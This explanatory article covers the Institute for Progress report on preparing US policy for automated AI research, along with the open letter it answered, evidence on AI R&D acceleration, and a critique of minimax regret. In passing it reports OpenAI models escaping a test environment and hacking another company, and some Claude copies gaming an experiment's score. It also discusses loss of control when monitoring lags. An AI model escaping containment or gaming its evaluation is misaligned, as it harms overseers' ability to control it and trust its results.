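# The Institute for Progress's 23 low-regret AI policy recommendations (August 2026)

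## The report, the letter it answered and the 23 recommendations

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* is a policy report on what the United States should do before AI systems take over most of the work of building better AI systems. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, published it on 6 August 2026 in response to an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies had released nine days earlier. Its seven authors make 23 recommendations, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for a federal AI testing center and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. They believe all 23 are worth carrying out even if the danger they worry about never arrives.

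### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable AI models, signed a short statement titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict exactly how much this would speed up progress, they wrote, but there is a real risk that capabilities will outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and society might then need to buy time. They added that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. Their one request was that the US government support international work on technical and governance tools with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

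IFP defines "automated AI research" as any use of AI to speed up AI research and development, which is already happening. It uses "fully automated" only for the case where AI systems run the whole process, a stated goal of several companies.

The signatories asked for the means to slow AI later, if it proves necessary, but some of the press misread this as a call to slow down now. The CNN report by Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, opened with staff urging the government to slow the pace of AI. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, correctly pointed out that the signatories did not ask anyone to pause or slow down at present. The blogger thezvi, a strong supporter, thought in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that this distinction made the letter work, because people could sign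 if they wanted the groundwork laid, whether or not they thought the time to act had come.

The personal comments on the letter's website support this. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity's survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. Others were much less enthusiastic. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* highlighted Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he thinks a planned approach is better than a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not sprawl. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option to exist, but much weaker evidence that they agree on when to use it.

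What drew attention was the seniority of the names. They included:

- **Anthropic:** its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several co-founders, among them Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark
- **OpenAI:** its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen
- **Meta:** the chief scientist of its AI division, Shengjia Zhao
- **Google:** Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment, and Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind
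- **Thinking Machines:** its chief scientist, John Schulman, who had earlier co-founded OpenAI

Staff from nearly a dozen firms signed the letter, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* named Microsoft and Mistral among those firms. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the letter.

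OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Google replied with a general sentence about developing AI safely, and Meta declined to comment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast interview the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society can harden itself. The timing helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. But Anthropic had already argued in June, before the incident, that the world would benefit from being able to slow dangerous AI work or halt it for a while.

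Accounts of the letter give different signature totals because people kept signing. Stan reported 1,134 names on the first day, the letter's own page at one point showed 1,171, and thezvi reported 1,224 the day after release. Clark, a signatory who writes a newsletter about AI research, later gave a total of about 1,337, which is consistent with IFP's "over 1,300".

### The report, the blog posts and the authors

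IFP read the letter as making three claims: that full automation of AI research is close, that it would be dangerous, and that building the option to pace it is a good response. IFP noted that the signatories had given no specific justification for any of the three. The first part of the report weighs those claims, and the rest sets out the recommendations.

A shorter version reached a wider audience as two guest posts on Noahpinion, the blog of the economics writer Noah Smith. The first, "Should we 'pace' AI self-improvement?", went up on or about 9 August, since Noahpinion's *Archive* (2026) lists it as less than an hour old, directly above a post of 8 August. The second, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, followed within days. Smith introduced it as coming "a few days" after the first, but the post itself calls the first "yesterday's post".

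Smith explained his reasons in a preface to the opening post by Fist and Khan. He wrote that he loves AI as a technology but also sees a substantial chance that it will kill most people on Earth within a decade or two, by designing viruses that a person, cult or rogue AI system then releases. He had stayed out of the argument about pacing, and he turned to IFP because he generally trusts its judgement.

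Clark (2026) also reviewed the report favourably in *Import AI 468* on 10 August. He compared AI development to a car with an accelerator but no brake pedal and few instruments, and welcomed the proposals as a way to add some. He was not a neutral reviewer, since he was a signatory and a co-founder of Anthropic.

Tim Fist and Saif Khan are the joint lead authors. The other five authors are Tao Burga, Arthur Tellis, Ben Schifman, Jonah Weinbaum and Olivia Scharfman. IFP lists Fist as its director of emerging technology policy and Khan as a distinguished technology fellow. Before working in policy, Fist spent four years as a machine learning engineer and led a strategy team at an AI hardware company, according to his profile at AIGI, an Oxford University institute where he is an affiliate. He has also studied AI and computing power as a national security question at the Center for a New American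 Security, another Washington think tank.

IFP's *Progress is a policy choice* describes the institute as a non-partisan organization, co-founded by Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney, that works to accelerate and shape scientific, technological and industrial progress. Besides AI, it covers skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and how governments fund science. Its money comes from foundations, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Open Philanthropy, Arnold Ventures and the Smith Richardson Foundation, and from individual donors such as Patrick and John Collison. It takes none from corporations or foreign governments. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress* records an early grant of $2,215,000 over a year and a half, awarded in October 2021 from the foundation's innovation policy program. Open Philanthropy has a separate program on risks from advanced AI.

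### Basic terms

*Compute* is the computing power, mostly specialized chips in data centers, that companies use to train and run AI models. Training produces the *model weights*, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so a thief who steals them doesn't need to repeat the training.

*Internal deployment* is a company's own use of a model, often before its public release and sometimes without one. Fist and Khan estimate that internal use usually starts weeks to months before release. Internal deployment matters here because the models that do AI research are often internal, and outsiders cannot examine them.

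The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. IFP wants it to become the government's hub for AI expertise.

In IFP's version of *pacing*, experts first set thresholds for the kinds of automated research that are likely to pose severe risks. If a company's research crosses one, the government gives the company incentives to move chips and people from that research to safety work or *diffusion*, the wider use of existing AI across the economy. IFP does not argue that any company has crossed a threshold.

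A few terms appear only in particular recommendations. *Compute verification* means using technical methods to check how another party uses its AI chips without seeing that party's secrets. *Resilience* is society's ability to withstand and recover from disruptions that AI causes. *Adversarial distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a rival's stronger model without permission.

### The five criteria

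The authors were not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs, and they worried in particular that governments would regulate badly. They therefore set a test for anything they would recommend now. Fist and colleagues call policies that pass it "low-regret". Any intervention should:

1. target only AI development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harms;
2. minimize any slowdown in the diffusion of existing AI capabilities, and ideally speed it up;
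3. impose low costs, or deliver clear benefits, even if automated AI research and the risks that come with it prove unlikely;
4. avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious labs and countries;
5. avoid establishing a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a small set of companies.

The executive summary words two of the criteria slightly differently from the main text. Its third criterion requires a policy to "have upside" even if the risks prove unlikely, so a policy that only had a low cost would fail it. The main text accepts either low cost or clear benefit. For the first criterion, the summary says policies should "focus on" serious and irreversible harms, while the main text says they should "target only" the activities behind those harms. The list above follows the main text and the blog post, which agree in substance.

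### The recommendations

IFP sorts its proposals into seven areas. The table uses their short names from the second blog post. AIVEC is the AI Verification Consortium, a partnership of government, industry and philanthropy that IFP proposes to create. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

| Area | No. | Recommendation | Who should act |
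|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 1 | Publish information on trends and risks in the automation of AI research | Frontier AI companies, industry bodies |
| Transparency | 2 | Require disclosure of risk management and of the rules models are trained to follow; require incident reports; protect whistleblowers | Congress |
| State capacity | 3 | Give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials and companies directly | Congress |
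| State capacity | 4 | Set clear roles for each agency in AI policy | White House |
| State capacity | 5 | Gather better intelligence on foreign AI development; counter threats to US AI companies | Intelligence agencies |
| Risk management | 6 | Write guidelines for managing rapid improvement in AI capabilities | CAISI |
| Verification | 7 | Set up AIVEC to prototype and deploy verification technology | CAISI, with industry |
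| Verification | 8 | Create shared hardware testbeds | AIVEC |
| Verification | 9 | Run prize competitions with philanthropic money | AIVEC, CAISI |
| Verification | 10 | Build a fully verifiable data center | AIVEC |
| Verification | 11 | Start verification research programs | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, National Science Foundation |
| Verification | 12 | Develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's cooperation | Intelligence agencies |
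| Resilience | 13 | Invest further in cybersecurity | National Security Agency, CAISI, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Office of the National Cyber Director |
| Resilience | 14 | Invest in defenses against biological threats | Congress, White House science office, Centers for Disease Control and Prevention |
| Competition with China | 15 | Strengthen export controls on chipmaking equipment | Congress, BIS |
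| Competition with China | 16 | Close gaps in controls on AI chips | Congress, BIS |
| Competition with China | 17 | Help industry counter adversarial distillation | Federal Trade Commission, Justice Department, BIS, CAISI, Congress |
| Competition with China | 18 | Keep track of who buys US chips | BIS |
| Competition with China | 19 | Agree on security guidelines for model weights and try them out in a government facility | Department of War, intelligence agencies, CAISI, federally funded research centers |
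| Competition with China | 20 | Ensure enough electricity for AI | Congress |
| Competition with China | 21 | Ensure that companies can build data centers in the US | Congress |
| Diplomacy | 22 | Use the AI dialogue with China to draft joint risk guidelines and prepare verification | US government |
| Diplomacy | 23 | Cooperate on risk guidelines and verification | Countries with national AI institutes |

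More than half of the 23 recommendations fall under two headings, verification (six) and competition with China (seven). Risk management has only one, although the guidelines in recommendation 6 would contain the thresholds for pacing.

Congress would have to act on eight of the 23 recommendations, alone or alongside agencies. Only the first is addressed to the companies alone, and IFP wants it to stay voluntary. Recommendations 8, 9 and 10 are for AIVEC, which would first have to be created under recommendation 7.

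## The authors' analysis: should automated AI research be slowed?

IFP recommends preparing to slow particular parts of automated AI research in case evidence of serious danger appears, but it does not recommend slowing the research today. It found measurable support for the claim that full automation is getting close. The arguments that automation is dangerous and that pacing is the remedy were mostly qualitative, and IFP could not rule them out.

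### How close is full automation?

IFP divides AI research into two skills: software engineering, which covers the code for experiments and training runs, and *research taste*, the ability to judge which experiments are worth trying.

Engineering is easier to measure. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, collects software tasks and estimates how long a skilled programmer needs for each. It then finds the task length at which a model still succeeds half the time (or 80% of the time, in a stricter version). IFP reports METR's older estimate that this *time horizon* doubles roughly every 7 months, which is a little over threefold growth a year. After METR revised its tasks for 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling in under four months, so IFP's figure, if anything, understates the pace. The measure was also becoming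 less useful. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models now finish almost everything in it.

Models have also become good at reproducing other people's research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Choosing what to research is a very different skill, and there is much less evidence about how well models do it.

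IFP's most striking evidence on taste is an Anthropic experiment in which, it writes, models achieved a 97% performance improvement against 23% for two human researchers. The percentages actually measure something narrower. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. It is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

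(strong model's score after the weak teaching − weak teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's best possible score − weak teacher's score)

A score of 0 means the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reached its full potential. Two researchers spent seven days refining four methods from earlier work and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and scored 0.97.

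IFP calls the time budgets similar, but they were similar only in calendar time. The nine copies logged 800 hours between them, at only about $22 an hour, while two people working eight-hour days for a week would log 112. The copies' best method scored 0.94 on unseen math tasks and 0.47 on unseen coding tasks. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training systems, the company found no statistically significant improvement.

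Anthropic had picked a problem with a single automatic score, which few alignment problems have. Some of the copies still tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Anthropic explains the success by suggesting that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of taste. Running many experiments may be enough to automate a lot of research, but the success isn't evidence that the models have taste.

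IFP's last piece of evidence is a simple METR forecast, based on trends like these, that AI will handle more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The companies' own dates are earlier. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

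Even if AI automates 99% of research, the work can go at most 100 times faster if people still do the remaining 1% at the old speed and nothing else can proceed while they do it. If people keep 10% of the work, the limit is ten times. The tasks that are hard to automate matter more as the others get faster. Help Net Security notes that a shortage of compute could also slow research.

### Is automation already speeding up AI progress?

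In August the evidence conflicted. Anthropic's benchmarks showed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, but IFP noted that independent testing by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, showed no recent speedup. (Epoch had found an earlier one. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures sped up, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.)

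METR published much better evidence on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Between 12 August and 29 October, its researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR based its estimate partly on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

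METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guessed that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, but called this estimate very uncertain. On a simple reading, without AI's help, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

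There are several reasons to think that a doubling is too high:

- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest.
- Progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, as METR acknowledged.
- Some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with rivals, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.
- Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. A company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without speeding up the growth of its training compute, so this doesn't flatly contradict METR. But if they are right, AI's share is probably below 80%.

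Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a road map for going faster, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. The estimate still deserves a good deal of weight. METR takes no payment for its work, and it had more access than any outsider before it. It also seems not to have been looking for this result. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the thezvi blog, wrote that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

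Epoch's index shows little sign of the speedup. Epoch puts progress at 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster. An outside index can also miss a speedup, because outsiders can only test models that they can run. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at public models can see a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear once METR adds Anthropic's unreleased models.

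OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's coding agents completed, unaided, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement could come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) noted.

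Ideas still come mostly from people. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant, and one credited it with key insights.

Naam uses this kind of data to calculate that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice group 80,000 Hours, had used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam thinks the forecasts based on benchmarks are badly wrong, and that the gap is widening.

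He is probably right about long, messy tasks, but this does not undermine METR's finding. An assistant that often fails at a four-hour job can still greatly speed up research if it is cheap, its failures are easy to spot and a researcher can run several at once. Two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running simultaneously at busy times. METR found the same pattern at Anthropic, where AI mostly assisted people and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

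The gains could compound, because better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. But further improvements also get harder to find. If each round of improvement adds more research capacity than the next round requires, progress keeps accelerating. Otherwise, the effect fades. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a model of this feedback in a July 2026 note for METR. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

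Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Todd extrapolates from less than a year of Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that near-full automation by the end of that year is plausible. The case that AI is already accelerating AI research is much stronger than it was when IFP wrote, but the case that full automation is one or two years away still depends on extrapolation and on research taste, which nobody measures well.

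### Three ways it could do harm

This worry predates the letter. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on automated AI research. Some participants expected extreme risks, while others saw only a mundane extension of existing software tools. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concluded that automation could be a source of "major strategic surprise" and that this justified preparing immediately, despite the experts' disagreement about how likely it was. IFP takes much the same view.

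IFP describes two ways automation could raise risk. It could make dangers arrive sooner, and it could reduce human oversight of how companies build new models. IFP derives three more specific risks from these.

Faster progress could favor attackers over defenders. IFP calls a field "offense-dominant" when nobody can develop and deploy defenses in time to meet a new capability. Biology is its main example. AI models can already design working viral genomes, and they outperform human virologists on questions about complex laboratory procedures. Automated research would also speed up software defenses to some extent. But Fist and Khan list strong personal protective equipment among the defenses against an engineered virus, and much of the work of manufacturing and distributing it would not go faster just because AI research did. This is the most convincing of the three risks, because it doesn't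 require a model to misbehave or an AI company to have bad intentions.

Companies could also lose control of their models. IFP points to the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026. Serious harm becomes more likely if models improve faster than the systems that monitor them, and competition gives companies a reason to spend on capabilities before monitoring. The danger would be greater if a company put a model with harmful tendencies in charge of building its successors.

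This risk doesn't depend much on a dramatic speedup. Oversight can weaken simply because there is more AI work than people can read closely. Infobae reported, for example, that in October each OpenAI researcher ran, on average, the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays every day, about 11 times as much as in May.

Automation could also concentrate power. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for three months before releasing it. At the old pace of progress, its staff would have models three months ahead of the public's. If the pace doubles and the wait stays the same, the gap grows to six months of progress at the old rate. A company with a large enough lead might gain a decisive advantage in hacking or persuasion, or a great deal of economic power. IFP admits that this is speculative and supports it mainly with historical examples of companies that abused their power.

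All of this is more worrying the faster AI progresses. IFP's worst scenarios assume that jumps as large as the one Claude Mythos made in hacking ability will arrive every week or even every day. A doubling of speed is much less than that. If one such jump came each year at the old pace, there would now be two a year, and one a day would require a speedup of more than 300 times. METR's finding makes compounding acceleration more plausible, but it is not evidence that weekly jumps are coming.

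### How IFP's conditional slowdown would work

"Pacing" can mean almost anything from a voluntary delay to a ban. In IFP's conditional version, research continues as before until a company crosses a risk threshold, which triggers the incentives to move chips and people. Some of those resources would go to running existing models for customers and building new applications, such as AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes. The rest would go to making further automation safer, through research on the models themselves or stronger defenses in society.

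Under this design, AI could still advance much faster than it does today. The design is meant to prevent the extreme case and to put the freed chips and people to good use in the meantime.

The design's main strength is that people who disagree about the future can both accept it. Those who think automation will never speed up AI research much should expect no company to reach the threshold, so they have little reason to object. Those who expect explosive progress get a way to slow it down. IFP also argues that without a plan, a frightened public may demand something cruder, such as the proposed ban on AI data centers, which would block useful applications along with the dangerous research. That public pressure does exist. The polling center AP-NORC titled an October 2026 survey "Most adults think AI is developing too fast", although this doesn't show which policies those adults would support.

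OpenAI has already done something similar on a small scale. After the July incident, it paused some of its training work while it strengthened security and monitoring. Its researchers' documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, and grew faster after the incident. So a frontier company can shift people toward safety within months if it chooses to. But OpenAI acted voluntarily after an accident, whereas IFP wants companies to act before one, possibly against their commercial interests. IFP doesn't say what incentives would be strong enough.

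It is also hard to separate dangerous research from safety research. Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment counts as safety work, but Anthropic hopes that better methods of this kind could train automated researchers to judge "fuzzier" tasks, which have no clear score and which current models handle poorly. A company that moved its staff from capabilities to this kind of safety research might automate AI research sooner.

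Someone outside the company also needs to be able to tell when it has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. Anthropic promised to publish its own analysis of whether it has. An outside group could raise the question only because Anthropic had given it access, and the public still can't see the evidence. Recommendation 6 covers how a federal body might set and check such thresholds.

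### Rival positions

Many people want to go further than IFP. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The best argument for stopping early is that a conditional plan works only if the government notices the danger and acts in time. IFP asks how long policymakers would have if progress stays exponential. If they would have only a few weeks, a plan that waits for a threshold will fail. The drawback of a ban is that it gives up the benefits of more advanced AI, including possible cures for diseases, because of risks that IFP considers plausible but poorly understood.

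A milder option is for the United States to limit its own companies without waiting for an international agreement. IFP accepts that this may already be feasible, because the threat of legal action could enforce the rules without any new technology. It objects that American companies might lose ground to Chinese ones. That risk is less serious if the US lead is large, since a country well ahead can slow down somewhat and stay ahead.

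When Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, President Trump and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, both disagreed, The Indian Express reported. Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. Huang regards safety as an engineering problem and expects the companies to solve it as they would any other product defect. Mowshowitz, in *AI #188*, adds that Huang turns into a "safety hawk" when asked what should happen if they can't. Both Huang and IFP would let research continue until there is evidence that the safety work is failing, but they differ on whether to prepare in advance to slow it down.

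The administration has accepted some safety measures. In the autumn, the leaders of the major technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, described as "morally binding". It allowed the companies to meet and agree on safety standards, and it called for *embedded evaluators*, independent experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. A moral commitment would not force a company to slow down, but evaluators could provide some of the information that IFP's thresholds require.

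Amodei has tried to start a slowdown without waiting for the government. In his essay of 12 September, quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and he supported embedded evaluators. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call. Critics then called Anthropic's approach contradictory because METR had found that the company had doubled its own pace.

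His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appeared on 30 November. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, it set out a five-part plan for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken alone. One was to delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, for security and alignment.

A company can do this immediately, and doing so shows rivals and lawmakers that it is willing to give something up for the slowdown it calls for. However, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and its competitors have not stopped theirs.

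## What "low-regret" means and whether the test is sound

The term "low-regret" comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. IFP's five criteria cover only half of the idea, because they limit what the country would lose if automated AI research proved harmless but don't require a policy to do much good if the research proved dangerous.

### Regret and minimax regret

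Suppose that someone has to choose without knowing which of several *states of the world* is the true one. The regret of a choice in a given state is the gap between the best result that any available choice would have given there and the result of the choice actually made:

regret = best possible result in that state − result of the choice made

In 1951 Leonard Savage proposed a rule based on this gap, called *minimax regret*. A planner finds the largest regret each choice could have in any state, then takes the choice where it is smallest. The rule needs no probabilities. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain that the rule appeals to public planners, who often can't agree on probabilities and want a clear procedure so that nobody suspects them of favoritism.

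A more pessimistic rule, *maximin*, picks the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. People sometimes confuse the two rules, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out, but they agree only in special cases. If a disaster would do almost the same damage whatever anyone did, tiny differences in that damage would settle the decision under maximin, while under minimax regret they would hardly count, because no choice would have helped much. This gives minimax regret an advantage in AI policy, where no available policy would prevent some of the worst scenarios.

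The word has an older use in climate policy. *No Regrets Options*, part of the third assessment report by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, defines a "no regrets" measure as one that cuts emissions at a negative net cost, meaning that its benefits exceed the cost of carrying it out. The glossary of NAB, Vanuatu's climate advisory board, counts only non-climate benefits, such as cheaper energy and less local pollution, and also calls these measures "measures worth doing anyway".

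IFP's "low-regret" is a weaker standard because it also allows policies with a small net cost. Such a policy works like insurance. The buyer loses the premium if nothing goes wrong, so the value of the insurance depends heavily on the payout if something does.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. They stand for losses in arbitrary units, so lower is better.

| Choice | Loss if risk absent | Loss if risk present | Regret if absent | Regret if present | Largest regret |
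|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Prepare | 5 | 40 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Slow down now | 30 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

If the risk is absent, doing nothing is best, with a loss of 0. If it is present, slowing down now is best, with a loss of 20. An option's regret in each case is its loss minus the loss of the best option. Preparing has the smallest maximum regret, so it wins under Savage's rule. Under maximin, slowing down now would win, because its worst loss is 30, compared with 40 for preparing.

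Someone willing to assign the risk a probability *p* can compare average losses instead. Doing nothing loses 100*p* on average, preparing loses 5 + 35*p*, and slowing down now loses 30 − 10*p*. Preparing beats doing nothing once the risk exceeds about 8%, and slowing down beats preparing above about 56%. People whose estimates of the risk fall anywhere between those two figures could therefore all agree to prepare.

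But this result depends on how well the preparation works. If it leaves a loss of 70 when the risk is present, instead of 40, preparing's largest regret rises to 50 and slowing down wins under Savage's rule. Preparing then has the lowest average loss only if the probability of the risk is between about 14% and 33%. With the other numbers unchanged, preparing wins under Savage's rule only if it cuts the loss when the risk is present from 100 to below 50.

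IFP's third criterion requires a policy to have low costs or clear benefits even if the risk proves unlikely. This limits only the 5 in this table and doesn't affect whether the other number is 40 or 70. Doing nothing would pass the criterion as the main text words it, because it has no costs. It would fail the executive summary's stricter version, which requires some upside, but a policy could meet that version without reducing the danger at all.

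IFP argues separately that its proposals would help, so the gap is in the test and not necessarily in the policies. It is still serious, because people disagree most about how much preparation helps. The figure of 40 assumes that the government notices the danger, has the right tools and acts in time. If Congress paid for the tools but nobody acted on the warning, the loss could be close to 100, plus the cost of preparing.

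### The choice of options and scenarios

Decision theorists have known since Savage's original paper that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the other options wins under his rule, which is a flaw. Suppose the example also included an immediate ban on advanced AI development, with a loss of 60 if the risk is absent and 0 if it is present. The lowest possible loss if the risk is present would then be 0 instead of 20. The largest regret would rise to 40 for preparing, stay at 30 for slowing down, and be 60 for the ban. Slowing down would now win, even though the losses from preparing and from slowing down have not changed.

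Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for public projects could exploit this. Political advocates could do something similar by making an extreme proposal. IFP's own argument is vulnerable to a similar problem because it compares careful preparation with a ban on AI data centers, which makes almost any alternative look attractive.

The deeper objection is that a rule that doesn't use probabilities will sometimes violate a principle that seems essential to rational choice. Savage himself published axioms in 1954 under which a rational person acts as if maximizing expected utility, using subjective probabilities. The rule also has defenders, including the economist Jörg Stoye, who has given eight axioms that together imply minimax regret.

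The list of scenarios matters as much as the list of options. Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner sets a single quantity, such as a budget, at most two scenarios determine the answer, however many the planner includes. The planner may therefore avoid arbitrary probabilities only by relying on an equally arbitrary choice of scenarios. In climate economics, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021) applied minimax regret on the assumption that one of six well-known climate models was correct. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) objects that nothing justifies this assumption, since all six could be wrong, and proposes adding a residual state for whatever the list leaves out. A list of only "risk absent" and "risk present" is even cruder, because automated AI research might cause moderate harm, or harm of a kind that nobody has described yet.

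Minimizing regret doesn't always favor the mild option either. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compared 100 climate policies across 100 possible states of the world and found that minimizing regret favored faster emissions cuts. A drastic policy can have the least regret if the dangerous states are bad enough and early action prevents enough of the damage.

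Anderson and Zachary assume a single decision that doesn't affect which scenario occurs. They acknowledge that real decisions open or close later options and can make some futures more likely. A two-column table leaves out both effects, which is a particular problem for a proposal like IFP's. IFP wants to prepare now so that the government can choose again later, and its measures against China could change how hard Chinese companies race.

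### What the five criteria add

IFP uses its criteria as pass-or-fail conditions instead of doing a calculation of this kind. That is reasonable when nobody has credible numbers, but it makes the wording of each condition important.

The first criterion confines policies to AI development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harms. IFP reserves "serious" for acute threats to national security or public safety, such as cyber and biological attacks that use AI, and excludes slower harms such as job losses. Irreversibility belongs in the test because waiting for evidence does much less damage when people can correct the mistake afterward. Read literally, the criterion would exclude several of IFP's own proposals, such as stockpiling respirators and building power lines, which don't target any AI development activity. It makes more sense as a rule that any restrictions should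 apply only to dangerous research.

Under the second criterion, slower use of existing AI counts against a policy. This can conflict with the first criterion when an existing model is itself dangerous. When the US government restricted the deployment of Claude Mythos because of its hacking ability, it addressed a serious harm by slowing diffusion. IFP argues that the restriction would have been unnecessary if computer systems had been highly secure and defenders had been able to patch them quickly. That is plausible for software but less convincing for biology, IFP's main example of a field that favors attackers.

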